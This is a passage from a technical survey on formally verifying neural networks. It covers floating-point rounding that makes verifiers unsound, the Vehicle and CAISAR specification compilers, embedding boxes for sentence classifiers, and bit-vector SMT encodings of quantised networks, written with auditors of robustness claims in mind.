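In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) credits Kai Jia and Martin Rinard with first showing, in 2021, that rounding can make a complete verifier give a wrong result for a network as it runs. The verifier declared an input robust, but the network gave a nearby input a different label. Szász and colleagues object that Jia and Rinard's method works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions, and their ICML 2025 spotlight paper asked whether the problem is more general.

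"No Soundness in the Real World" distinguishes two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever order the hardware does the operations in. The paper proves that the first doesn't imply the second, and a sum of three numbers shows why. Suppose a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2^53 with interval arithmetic, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. If it adds 1 + 1 first, every result is exact, so its interval contains only the correct real-number sum, 2^53 + 2. A machine that starts from 2^53 and adds the 1s one at a time in double precision rounds each of them away and returns 2^53, which is outside the interval.

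Szász and colleagues tested this gap by giving eight verifiers, in ten configurations, networks with hidden behaviour based on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They used 100 images and ran one test of precision and three increasingly difficult tests of summation order on each configuration. All ten configurations passed the easiest order test, four passed the next, and none passed the hardest or the precision test. Changing only the number of images processed together can change the summation order. With the same software on the same graphics processor, one network labelled 0.11% of test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

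These networks show that the verifiers' guarantee can fail, but not how often it would fail for an honest developer. Murray's experiments give a better idea of that. They concern a certifier, a program that can prove robustness but doesn't search for counterexamples. Its code has a machine-checked proof, and it calculates in exact fractions. For each of three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found 30 false certificates and then stopped looking. All of them involved distances ε between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no violation.

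The search did find false certificates at the normal distances after an adversary had altered the same classifiers' weights: 24 for the digit classifier, 204 for the clothing classifier and 370 for the classifier of small colour photographs. The certifier could not tell the altered networks from the originals. An auditor who trusts the developer can probably ignore rounding when ε and the margins are large, but an audit is meant to avoid relying on that trust.

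### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to make the verifier follow the deployed network's arithmetic exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the machine always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the machine's order, precision and rounding rule. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give that result, and the researchers suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard in general. Szász's slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) announce two verifiers that can handle any order, but the work was still being prepared for publication in February 2026.

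Murray uses a classical error bound that holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to search for an extreme one. If a neuron adds n products in a format with relative rounding error u, the result is off by at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2^−24, so for a neuron with 3,072 inputs (1 + u)^n − 1 is about 0.00018.

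The certifier carries this error forward through the layers. If D is the largest possible error in the output of one layer, the next layer's error is at most

α · D + β

where α limits how much the layer can magnify an existing error and β limits the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can become too large for the format, since the error bound fails if one does.

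The final check concerns the margin m, the winning class's lead over a rival class in the running network's output. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the real-number margin can change as the input moves, so within distance ε it can fall by at most L · ε. A certifier that ignores rounding would accept the input if m is greater than L · ε. Murray's requires

m − L · ε − (E1 + E2) > 0

for every rival class. E1 limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E2 does the same for any other input within ε. The argument needs both because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the real-number network: it has to pass from the running network to the real one at the original input, and back again at the other. With a margin of 0.50, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, the margin could fall by 0.36, which leaves 0.14. The certifier would accept the input if each error term were 0.05 and reject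 it if each were 0.08.

This method rejects some inputs that a real-arithmetic certifier would accept. Murray measured this effect on six networks, for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST), handwritten characters (two EMNIST networks), particle physics data (HIGGS) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified as robust in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the certifier also runs the model in 64-bit arithmetic and uses measurements from those runs to tighten the bounds.

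| Network | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is severe. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, which is 207 times as large as ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. The network's size is not the cause, since EMNIST-ByClass has the same architecture and loses about one percentage point. Time is hardly an obstacle, because the worst-case check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes per network. The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments, but on the altered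 networks it did so by certifying nothing at the normal distances.

Other verifiers that account for floating-point execution do worse. On five image networks, Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN. As shipped for 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly proved 90.46% of the MNIST images both robust and correctly classified, but at most 0.02% on each of the other four networks. Even a modified version that undercounts the rounding error, and so favours GPUPoly, proved only 3.00% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.26% in real arithmetic. Another approach translates the network into C for general program verifiers. It had been applied to networks of up to 170,000 parameters, smaller than any in Murray's comparison, and solved few of the problems.

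Sources also disagree about what some of these tools guarantee. Murray lists DeepPoly, the method behind GPUPoly, as sound for a network's floating-point execution, yet it failed two of the four tests by Szász and colleagues. Its failure on the precision test is unsurprising, since the verifier worked in 64-bit arithmetic and the network's deviant behaviour appeared in 32-bit. Its failure on the order test is harder to excuse. An auditor should ask which number formats and orders of addition a claim of floating-point soundness covers.

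Murray's method covers only networks of fully connected layers with ReLU or similarly simple activations, and it measures the distance between inputs as straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The theory doesn't cover functions that introduce rounding themselves, such as tanh, or special hardware routines that merge several operations or mix precisions. At 16-bit precision the certifier proves nothing, because the error bounds are larger than the margins. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step, and they assume a few properties of matrices. Murray developed the proofs with generative AI and audited the definitions and theorem statements. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified.

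For the experiments, Murray ran the networks through plain NumPy, one operation at a time, because TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero, which breaks the standard rules that the main theorem assumes. An appendix extends the theory to that behaviour, but the extension has no machine-checked proof.

### Details an auditor would need

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a study from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, distinguishes four levels of model description, each adding detail to the one before. Only the fourth guarantees bit-identical outputs. Comparing an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB query with these levels shows what the file and query leave out.

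| Level of description | What it fixes | Present in the two files? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The operators and how they connect | Yes, through the graph and opset, but the definitions are in prose |
| Number formats | Precision, and what happens on overflow | Formats yes, overflow only partly |
| Order of operations | The sequence of additions, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh | No |
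| Execution | Processor, compiler, rounding mode, merged operations | No |

To reproduce an output exactly, an auditor would need the opset, the precision of the weights and of every intermediate result, the runtime's name, version and settings, the processor, and the order of evaluation. A developer could record these in the ONNX file's metadata, but nothing would require a runtime to follow them. On hardware that changes the order of evaluation from run to run, there is no single order to record. Because of these differences, a tiny violation found on one machine can disappear on another, which is one reason VNN-COMP judges counterexamples with a tolerance.

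Auditors can often avoid needing all this by asking for a proof with a safety margin. In the example network, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes y by less than a millionth, whatever order the machine does the operations in. If a verifier returns "unsat" for y ≥ 1.249, the original claim that y stays below 1.25 holds for the running network, even if the query declares its variables as `real`. The auditor changes one constant in the query and needs to know only the opset, the precision and that the runtime follows standard rounding.

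It is hard to bound the rounding error over the whole input region. Valot and colleagues also give the deployed model an error budget, but they measure its difference from the original model on a test dataset, which leaves all other inputs unchecked. An error bound like Murray's covers every input in the region, but such bounds are currently available only for fully connected networks in 32-bit or higher precision. For anything else, the auditor has to either estimate the rounding error or use an exact copy of the developer's machine.

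## Turning a written requirement into queries

A developer can state a robustness claim in one sentence, such as "No change of at most 1/255 to any colour value makes the network relabel this photograph." A verifier needs the same claim as bounds on numbered inputs. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes three colour channels of 224 by 224 pixels, or 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 inputs. Each input needs a lower and an upper bound, so the query contains 301,056 bounds. The network has 1,000 possible labels, so the query also contains 999 comparisons between scores, joined by "or". At about 40 characters a line, the file is about 12 megabytes.

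Such a file can easily contain a mistake that is hard to spot. If one wrong line held a colour value fixed, the verifier would still return "unsat", but its proof would cover fewer images than the sentence does. An auditor could more easily review a text close to the sentence and let a program write the bounds. Two research compilers, Vehicle and CAISAR, work this way. They translate a human-readable language into the low-level queries that verifiers accept.

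### The claim as a Vehicle specification

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, describe a language in which an engineer writes a requirement once. The compiler then translates it for verifiers, for training software and for Agda, the proof assistant. The photograph claim would look roughly like this, following the pattern of Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial on handwritten digits:

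```
type Image = Tensor Real [3,224,224]

@network
classify : Image -> Tensor Real [1000]

@dataset
photo : Image

@parameter
label : Index 1000

@parameter
epsilon : Real

close : Image -> Bool
close x = forall c h w .
  -epsilon <= x ! c ! h ! w - photo ! c ! h ! w <= epsilon

keepsLabel : Image -> Bool
keepsLabel x = forall j . j != label =>
  classify x ! label > classify x ! j

@property
robust : Bool
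robust = forall x . close x => keepsLabel x
```

The exclamation mark picks an element out of an array. An image x is `close` if each of its colour values is within epsilon of the corresponding value in the photograph, and it passes `keepsLabel` if the original label scores higher than every other. The quantifiers `forall c h w` and `forall j` range over finitely many positions, so the compiler can write out every case. The quantifier `forall x` ranges over infinitely many images, so the verifier has to handle it.

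An auditor can read these 18 lines and question some of the choices in them. A tie between two scores counts as a violation, because `keepsLabel` uses a strict inequality. The lines also don't restrict x to the range from 0 to 1, so where the photograph has a black pixel, x may contain a negative colour value, which no camera produces. A proof would still cover every real image, but a counterexample might not be a real image, so the auditor could ask for one more line that restricts x to that range.

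The user supplies the network, the photograph, the label and the value of epsilon on the command line, not in the specification. With epsilon set to 0, the same 18 lines require only that the network label one photograph correctly, so the auditor needs the command as well as the specification.

### What the compiler does

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, set out the algorithm. For the photograph claim it works like this:

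1. The compiler negates the claim. The query becomes a search for an x that is close to the photograph and on which some rival label scores at least as high as the original.
2. It replaces each use of the network with two new arrays, X for the input and Y for the output, and notes the equation X = x.
3. It solves these equations for the author's own variables and substitutes the result. Here it simply writes X wherever x stood.
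4. It merges uses of the network that have the same input.
5. It splits the arrays into single numbers and writes the VNN-LIB file.

With step 1, nobody has to negate the claim by hand, which was one of the easier ways to get a query wrong. Step 3 is necessary because a VNN-LIB query can refer only to a network's own variables. This step takes more work when the specification calculates the network's inputs from other variables. For example, if the specification contains f([a0 + a1, a0 − a1]), the compiler has to solve x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1 for a0 and a1, which gives a0 = (x0 + x1)/2 and a1 = (x0 − x1)/2.

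The standard method for solving such equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, which for the photograph would mean about 3 × 10^15 steps. Vehicle therefore tries to substitute a whole array at once, and works on rows and single elements only if that fails. In tests on robustness and monotonicity claims with 100 to 6,000 inputs, its compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, while a version that always worked on single elements soon became impractical. VGG-16 has 25 times as many inputs as the largest case tested.

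Taken literally, `keepsLabel` runs the network twice for each of 999 rival labels, so without the merging in step 4, the verifier would have to analyze 1,998 copies of VGG-16.

The compiler rejects requirements that put a "there is" inside a "for every", such as "for every output there is an input that produces it", because verifiers only search for a single satisfying input. It also rejects a specification if it cannot recover the author's variables from the network's inputs.

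### From metres to network inputs

The photograph claim already uses the network's own units, but most engineering requirements concern quantities in metres, seconds or degrees, which developers usually rescale before a network receives them. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about the rescaled numbers with a proof about the real quantities.

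One example is a network that steers a car along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind, using the current and previous readings of an imprecise position sensor. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

No neural network verifier can check this directly, because it involves the wind and the car's motion over time. The researchers proved in Agda that the car stays on the road if the network meets a simpler condition. Whenever both sensor readings, s_now and s_prev, are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output y must satisfy

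−1.25 < y + 2·s_now − s_prev < 1.25

An auditor can see where 3.25 comes from: half the road's width plus the sensor error. The Vehicle specification states this condition in metres and defines the rescaling x = (s + 4)/8, which turns readings between −4 and 4 into numbers between 0 and 1. The compiler inverts this to s = 8x − 4, substitutes it, and produces two queries, one for each way of violating the condition:

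- x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≤ 2.75
- x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≥ 5.25

Both queries have to be unsat. A road-safety engineer who has never trained a network can judge whether 3.25 and 1.25 are the right numbers, but would make little sense of 0.90625 and 5.25. The written condition covers readings of less than 3.25 metres, whereas the queries also include 3.25 itself. This difference is harmless because the proof then covers slightly more than the condition requires.

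### Linking queries to the property

One property can produce many queries. Some verifiers' input formats have no "or". In those formats, the photograph claim would need 999 queries, one for each rival label, and it holds only if all 999 are unsat. An auditor who received 998 query files, each with an "unsat" verdict, could not tell from these alone that one was missing.

Vehicle therefore writes the queries together with a verification plan, which records how each query relates to the property it came from. After the verifier runs, Vehicle uses the plan to combine the answers into one verdict on the property. Newer versions of Vehicle also save any counterexample as values of the variables in the original specification. For the car, the auditor would get two sensor readings in metres and could test them against the written condition.

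Vehicle can also save a proof cache. According to the manual page *Verifying a specification*, the cache contains the specification text, the verdict, the parameter values, and the path and hash of each network and dataset file. The cache therefore links the query to the model, which VNN-LIB does not do. A `validate` command later recalculates the hashes and fails if a file has changed.

The command does not rerun the verifier, so it confirms only that the files are the same. The cached verdict is whatever the original run recorded. During that run, Vehicle loads the network from disk repeatedly and does not detect whether someone replaces the file partway through. An auditor who runs the verification personally can prevent this by working on a read-only copy.

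### CAISAR and the rewritten network

CAISAR, from the French research body CEA, takes specifications written in WhyML, the language of the Why3 program-proving tool. A specification can refer directly to an ONNX file and a dataset, then state a property for every row of the dataset. *The CAISAR Platform* lists nine tools that CAISAR can call. Six, including the verifiers α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, are specialised for machine-learning models, and the other three are general SMT solvers.

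CAISAR closes the embedding gap by putting the rescaling into the network. One ACAS Xu property requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The usual query files contain rescaled numbers, in which 1,500 becomes (1500 − 7.519)/373.95, or about 3.991. A CAISAR user writes 1,500 and defines the rescaling as two short functions. CAISAR then builds a new ONNX file that takes the original quantities, rescales them, runs the network and converts the result back. CAISAR can also join several networks into one file, so that a verifier limited to a single network can handle a property that involves two.

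The argument for CAISAR's approach is that existing verifiers support ONNX operators more widely than they support complicated queries. Its drawback, shared with the altered benchmarks in VNN-COMP, is that the verifier checks a network that nobody deploys. CAISAR (2024) has an option to save the generated network, and an auditor should ask for that file.

The rewriting also slows verifiers down. On ten ACAS Xu properties, PyRAT settled six in their usual form and only two with the rescaling inside the network, although its answers never contradicted each other. Marabou could not read the new files because it lacks one of the operators that CAISAR adds. Marabou's Python version could read them, but it reported counterexamples to three properties that hold. One possible cause is that CAISAR writes numbers in 64-bit precision, whereas the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit. CAISAR exposed these errors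 by sending one specification to several verifiers, which is an advantage for an auditor.

For the general SMT solvers, CAISAR translates the ONNX file itself into SMT-LIB, so that the network becomes part of the formula. In such a translation, the first neuron of the two-input example network could look like this:

```
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= (+ x1 x2 (- 1.0)) 0.0)
                   (+ x1 x2 (- 1.0))
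                   0.0)))
```

`ite` means "if, then, else". As with any self-contained formula, the auditor has to trust the translator, because it determines what each ONNX operator means and how each weight is written.

### Trusting the compiler

With either tool, the auditor reviews a short text and relies on the compiler to translate it correctly into queries. If the compiler dropped one of the 999 rival labels, the verifier would check a weaker claim, and an "unsat" verdict would look like proof of the full one.

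Nobody has yet published a formal proof that Vehicle's compiler is correct. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that each step preserves the meaning of the specification. They also argue that, because only the equation solver does arithmetic, the compiler is numerically sound for any number type for which the solver is. This condition is realistic for exact fractions but hard to meet in floating point, where rounding can make a rescaling impossible to reverse. In 32-bit floating point, for example, (s + 4)/8 gives 0.5 both when s is 0 and when s is 0.00000001.

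A full proof that compilation is correct would have to start from the formal semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0, define the meaning of the specification language in the same way, and show that compilation preserves that meaning. A certificate for the low-level queries would then also count as a certificate for the readable specification. Daggitt and colleagues leave this proof to future work, and the CAISAR paper doesn't describe a proof of its translation either.

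Until such a proof exists, an auditor can test the compiler. For a robustness claim, the script that would check a handwritten query's bounds works just as well on the compiler's output. For other claims, the auditor can pick random inputs and check that the specification and the queries agree on which ones are violations. Compiling is fast enough to repeat, since Vehicle turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second on a laptop processor. On balance, relying on a compiler seems better than writing queries by hand, because many people use the same compiler and any of them may find its bugs, whereas an error in a handwritten query affects one claim and perhaps nobody ever looks at that query again.

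### Sentences as boxes

For the car and ACAS Xu, a formula connects the requirement's units with the network's inputs, and the compiler can invert it, but text has no such formula. VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark covers two small networks that classify sentences. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, because EU legislation requires chatbots to answer that question honestly. The other deals with medical queries.

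According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's proposers took a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generated variations by changing characters and words and by having a language model write paraphrases. Sentence-BERT, another language model, turned each variation into a list of numbers, and the network receives 30 numbers per sentence. For each of the 30 positions, the proposers took the smallest and largest values among the variations. These limits form a box in 30-dimensional space, and the query is whether the network misclassifies any point in it. The benchmark has 1,080 such queries.

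Each box needs only 60 bounds, while the photograph needs about 5,000 times as many. An auditor could read all 60 in a minute but would learn nothing from them, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning that a person could check.

The box also fits the sentences loosely. Their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them, would fit more tightly, but it takes too long to calculate in many dimensions, so *ANTONIO* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, uses boxes. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of them may be far from any of the sentences that defined it. Verifiers failed to prove the correct label for boxes drawn naively around the data, and the benchmark's proposers trained their networks specifically on these regions.

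Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, examine how much such a proof shows about real sentences. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. For regions of equal width around a single sentence, they found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences with the same meaning. Boxes built from variations did better on both counts because their size and shape were more suitable.

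A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. One of the language model's paraphrases of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about being human. If that sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT. The verified file contains only a network of about 4,000 parameters, which takes Sentence-BERT's output as its input. If the developer updates Sentence-BERT, the old boxes no longer describe the same sentences. An auditor therefore has to review the list of variations and the exact version of the embedding model, then test new paraphrases to see how many fall inside the boxes and how many of those belong there. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting both rates alongside the percentage of regions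 verified.

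## Bit-vector encodings of quantised and binarised networks

Many devices run quantised networks because small integers take less memory and energy than floating-point numbers. For example, Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*). Binarised networks go furthest and use a single bit for each weight and activation.

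Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, so an SMT-LIB formula can describe exactly what a quantised or binarised network computes, including its rounding. But the formula has to contain all the weights, so it can become very large, and a proof about the formula is useful only if the formula matches the code on the device.

### Fixed-width integers in SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB has a theory of bit-vectors, which are fixed-width rows of bits. *Fixed_Size_BitVectors* (Ranise, Tinelli and Barrett, 2007) describes the theory's types and functions in English because each width is a separate type and there are infinitely many widths. The logic QF_BV consists of bit-vector formulas without quantifiers such as "for all". Its operations, such as addition, multiplication, shifts and comparisons, match processor instructions.

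Arithmetic in this logic wraps around. An 8-bit register has 256 states, so 250 + 10 gives 4. The bits 11111111 represent 255 when read as unsigned and −1 when read as signed, because the leftmost bit then counts as −128. Addition produces the right bits under both readings, but the result of a comparison can depend on the reading, so the logic has an unsigned "less than" (`bvult`) and a signed one (`bvslt`).

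To turn the two-input example network into an integer network, let the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The constant 1 in the first neuron becomes 4, and the limit of 1.25 on the output becomes 5:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 8))

(define-fun relu ((s (_ BitVec 8))) (_ BitVec 8)
  (ite (bvslt s #x00) #x00 s))

(define-fun h1 () (_ BitVec 8) (relu (bvsub (bvadd x1 x2) #x04)))
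(define-fun h2 () (_ BitVec 8) (relu (bvsub x1 x2)))
(define-fun y  () (_ BitVec 8) (bvadd h1 h2))

(assert (bvule x1 #x04))
(assert (bvule x2 #x04))
(assert (bvsge y #x05))
(check-sat)
```

`#x04` is the number 4 in eight bits, `bvule` means unsigned "at most", and `bvsge` means signed "at least". The largest value of y is 4, so the query is unsat. An auditor could confirm this by running all 25 input pairs.

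If the input limits had used the signed comparison `bvsle`, the byte 255 would count as −1 and pass the limit of 4. At (4, 255), the first sum is 255, which is −1 as a signed byte, so the ReLU outputs 0. The second sum is 4 − 255 = −251, which wraps around to 5. So y is 5, and a solver would report a violation at an input that the device never receives.

Register width also affects the result. Suppose the two sums before the ReLUs are stored in signed 3-bit registers, which range from −4 to 3. At (4, 4) the first sum should be 4, but its bits, 100, represent −4 in a signed 3-bit register, so h1 becomes 0 instead of 4. The same happens to h2 at (4, 0). The claim that y stays below 5 still holds, because these errors only lower the output. But the 8-bit network also satisfies the claim that y is never below 4 when x1 is 4, and the 3-bit network violates it at both inputs. If the register for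 y were also 3 bits wide, the constant 5 would become −3 in a signed comparison, and the original query would be sat at (0, 0).

The width is therefore part of the claim. Henzinger and colleagues calculate a safe width from a lower limit lb and an upper limit ub on a signed value:

1 + log2(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1)

Both sums in the example lie between −4 and 4, so the registers need 4 bits (1 + log2(5) ≈ 3.3, rounded up). The intermediate result x1 + x2 can reach 8 and wrap around in a 4-bit register, but subtracting 4 wraps it back, so the final sum is still correct.

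### Scaling, rounding and clipping

The example network needs no rounding because its weights are whole numbers. Most networks have fractional weights, which are usually multiplied by a power of two and the result rounded. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, use B bits for each value and reserve F of them for the fraction, so an integer n stands for n / 2^F.

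Take a neuron with weights 0.75 and −0.5 and a bias (the constant that the neuron adds) of 0.25. With F = 4, these become 12, −8 and 4. Giacobbe and colleagues then calculate the output from two integer inputs a and b in three steps:

- Sum: s = 12·a − 8·b
- Scale and add the bias: r = (s shifted right by 4 bits) + 4
- Clip: c = 0 if r is negative, 112 if r is at least 112, and r otherwise

The shift divides by 16 because the product of two scaled numbers contains the factor 16 twice. The upper limit of 112 is 7 in scaled form, and it keeps the result within an 8-bit register. In SMT-LIB, the shift is `bvashr` and the clipping takes two nested `ite` expressions. For the inputs 1.5 and 0.8125, a is 24 and b is 13. Then s is 184, the shift rounds 11.5 down to 11, and r is 15, which represents 0.9375 instead of the exact answer, 0.96875.

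A neuron's weighted sum needs a wider register than its inputs. Each product of two B-bit numbers takes up to 2B bits, and adding k products takes about log2(k) more. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit inputs and weights therefore needs 26 bits.

The published encodings differ in how they describe rounding and where they add the bias. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the rounding as truncation towards zero, but they encode it as an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. The results are the same for positive sums. For s = −184, truncation gives −11 and the shift gives −12, so with a bias of 12 the neuron would output 1 under the description and 0 under the formula. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias before the shift instead of after it, so the bias keeps fractional digits that the earlier version rounds away. They describe their rounding as to the nearest value, but their formula also rounds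 down. The two papers share two of their three authors, yet their encodings can differ by one unit per neuron. An auditor would have to find out which version, if either, the device's software library uses.

### What bit-blasting does

Most bit-vector solvers rely on bit-blasting, which rewrites a formula about numbers as one about single bits. They then pass the result to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over true/false variables has a solution. cvc5 (2022), a widely used SMT solver, works this way, with CaDiCaL as its default SAT solver.

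Multiplying two 2-bit numbers shows how it works. Write the numbers as a1a0 and b1b0, and the product as p3p2p1p0. Long multiplication on paper gives:

- p0 = a0 and b0
- p1 = (a1 and b0) xor (a0 and b1)
- carry = (a1 and b0) and (a0 and b1)
- p2 = (a1 and b1) xor carry
- p3 = (a1 and b1) and carry

"Xor" is true when exactly one side is true. When two 2-bit numbers are multiplied as 3 × 3, all four input bits are 1, and the result is 1001 in binary, or 9. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 "and" gates to form the partial products and about 250 more gates to add those products.

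The weights are constants, so a verifier can avoid most of this work. Multiplying an input a by 12 means adding 8·a and 4·a, which only require shifting the bits of a. An average 8-bit weight contains four 1s and needs three additions, or roughly 120 gates. A neuron with 784 inputs then needs about 94,000 gates for its products and another 66,000 to add them, and a layer of 64 such neurons needs about 10 million.

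The order in which products are added also affects the solver's performance. A processor adds products one at a time into a single register, so a carry from the first product can pass through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half repeatedly, so that every product passes through about 10 additions. Both formulas have the same solutions, but the solver performed far better on the balanced one. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers considerably slowed the solver Bitwuzla, so it rewrites each dot product with non-negative multiplications and a single subtraction at the end.

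### Solver times and what they bought

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. For 200 images, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most 1 could alter the label, and for another 100 they allowed changes of up to 2. They gave the solver Boolector 16 hours per query. Three other solvers ran out of time or memory even at 6 bits.

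They also verified the original network over the real numbers with the older tool Reluplex and compared the verdicts. The last two columns of the table give the share of the 244 images that every method could settle.

| Bits | Median time, one long sum | Median time, balanced sum | Robust over the reals, vulnerable as integers | Vulnerable over the reals, robust as integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
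| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | over 16 h | 1 h 29 min | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | over 16 h | 3 h 41 min | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | over 16 h | 5 h 34 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | over 16 h | 8 h 58 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 25% at 6 bits is probably ordinary loss of accuracy. The 6-bit network labelled only 73.4% of these images correctly when they were unmodified, compared with 94.7% for the original, and a mislabelled image counts as not robust. At 8 bits, which is closer to industrial practice, a proof about the real-valued network was wrong for the quantised one, in one direction or the other, on about 3% of images.

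More bits do not always make a network more robust. Giacobbe and colleagues found that some images were safe at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. They also constructed a small network that is robust with one fractional bit, vulnerable with two, and robust again with three. An auditor therefore can't assume that a proof about the 16-bit version of a network holds for the 8-bit version that the developer ships.

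The same encoding can express claims about two runs of a network. The researchers trained a predictor of students' mathematics scores and asked how far the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. They put two copies of the network into one formula and raised the permitted difference until the query became unsat. The resulting bound was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 at every precision, so ordinary accuracy testing would not have exposed the change.

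With this method, queries on a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons took a median of 3 hours 39 minutes at 6 bits, and every query timed out at 7 bits and above.

Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas easier to solve. They first calculate interval bounds for every neuron, using the integer arithmetic of the quantised network. If the bounds show that a neuron's sum is always negative, its output is 0 and the formula needs no clipping for that neuron. The bounds also give the smallest safe register widths. Finally, they reuse multiplications, so if the formula already contains 3·x, a shift gives 6·x.

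On a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes, and therefore 52,650 parameters, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The method settled all 99 queries that allowed pixel changes of 1 and 54 of the 97 that allowed changes of 4, where the earlier method settled one. On pictures of clothing, it settled 76 of 87 queries with changes of 1 and 18 of 44 with changes of 4. Removing the interval bounds cut the number of settled digit queries from 318 to 107, while removing the narrower registers cut it by only 3.

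### Whether integers make the problem harder

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying a quantised network against a bit-vector specification is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. It includes all of NP, the class to which verification over the real numbers belongs, and most researchers believe that it also contains much harder problems. Henzinger and colleagues present the theorem as partly explaining why existing tools are slow on quantised networks.

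The theorem depends on measuring a problem's size by the length of a file that gives each register's width as an ordinary number. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a register of that width holds a million bits, so a single input can be exponentially longer than the file that describes the network. The proof relies on networks that no manufacturer builds, whose registers store the complete truth table of a logical formula with one bit for each row.

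Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verification is NP-complete when the weights are already in the target format, with either linear or bit-vector specifications. It is PSPACE-complete when the file gives exact fractional weights and a separate number format, and the specification uses bit-vector logic. The PSPACE result holds for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a constant exponent width. The exact complexity for floating point in general is still unknown.

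Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language. Their results suggest that this is only part of the cause, since bit-vector specifications add nothing when the weights are already quantised. An auditor who receives an 8-bit network with 8-bit weights has an NP-complete problem, as with a real-valued network, so the theorem does not explain why Boolector needed hours.

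The earlier paper *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) borrows techniques from software verification and presents its experimental results as contradicting the claim that quantised networks are harder to verify. On one ACAS Xu property, its method was faster than the verifier Marabou and settled more queries. This is weak evidence about difficulty, though, because Marabou cannot verify quantised networks, and fast times on one benchmark cannot contradict a theorem about the worst case.

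### Two other ways to write the arithmetic

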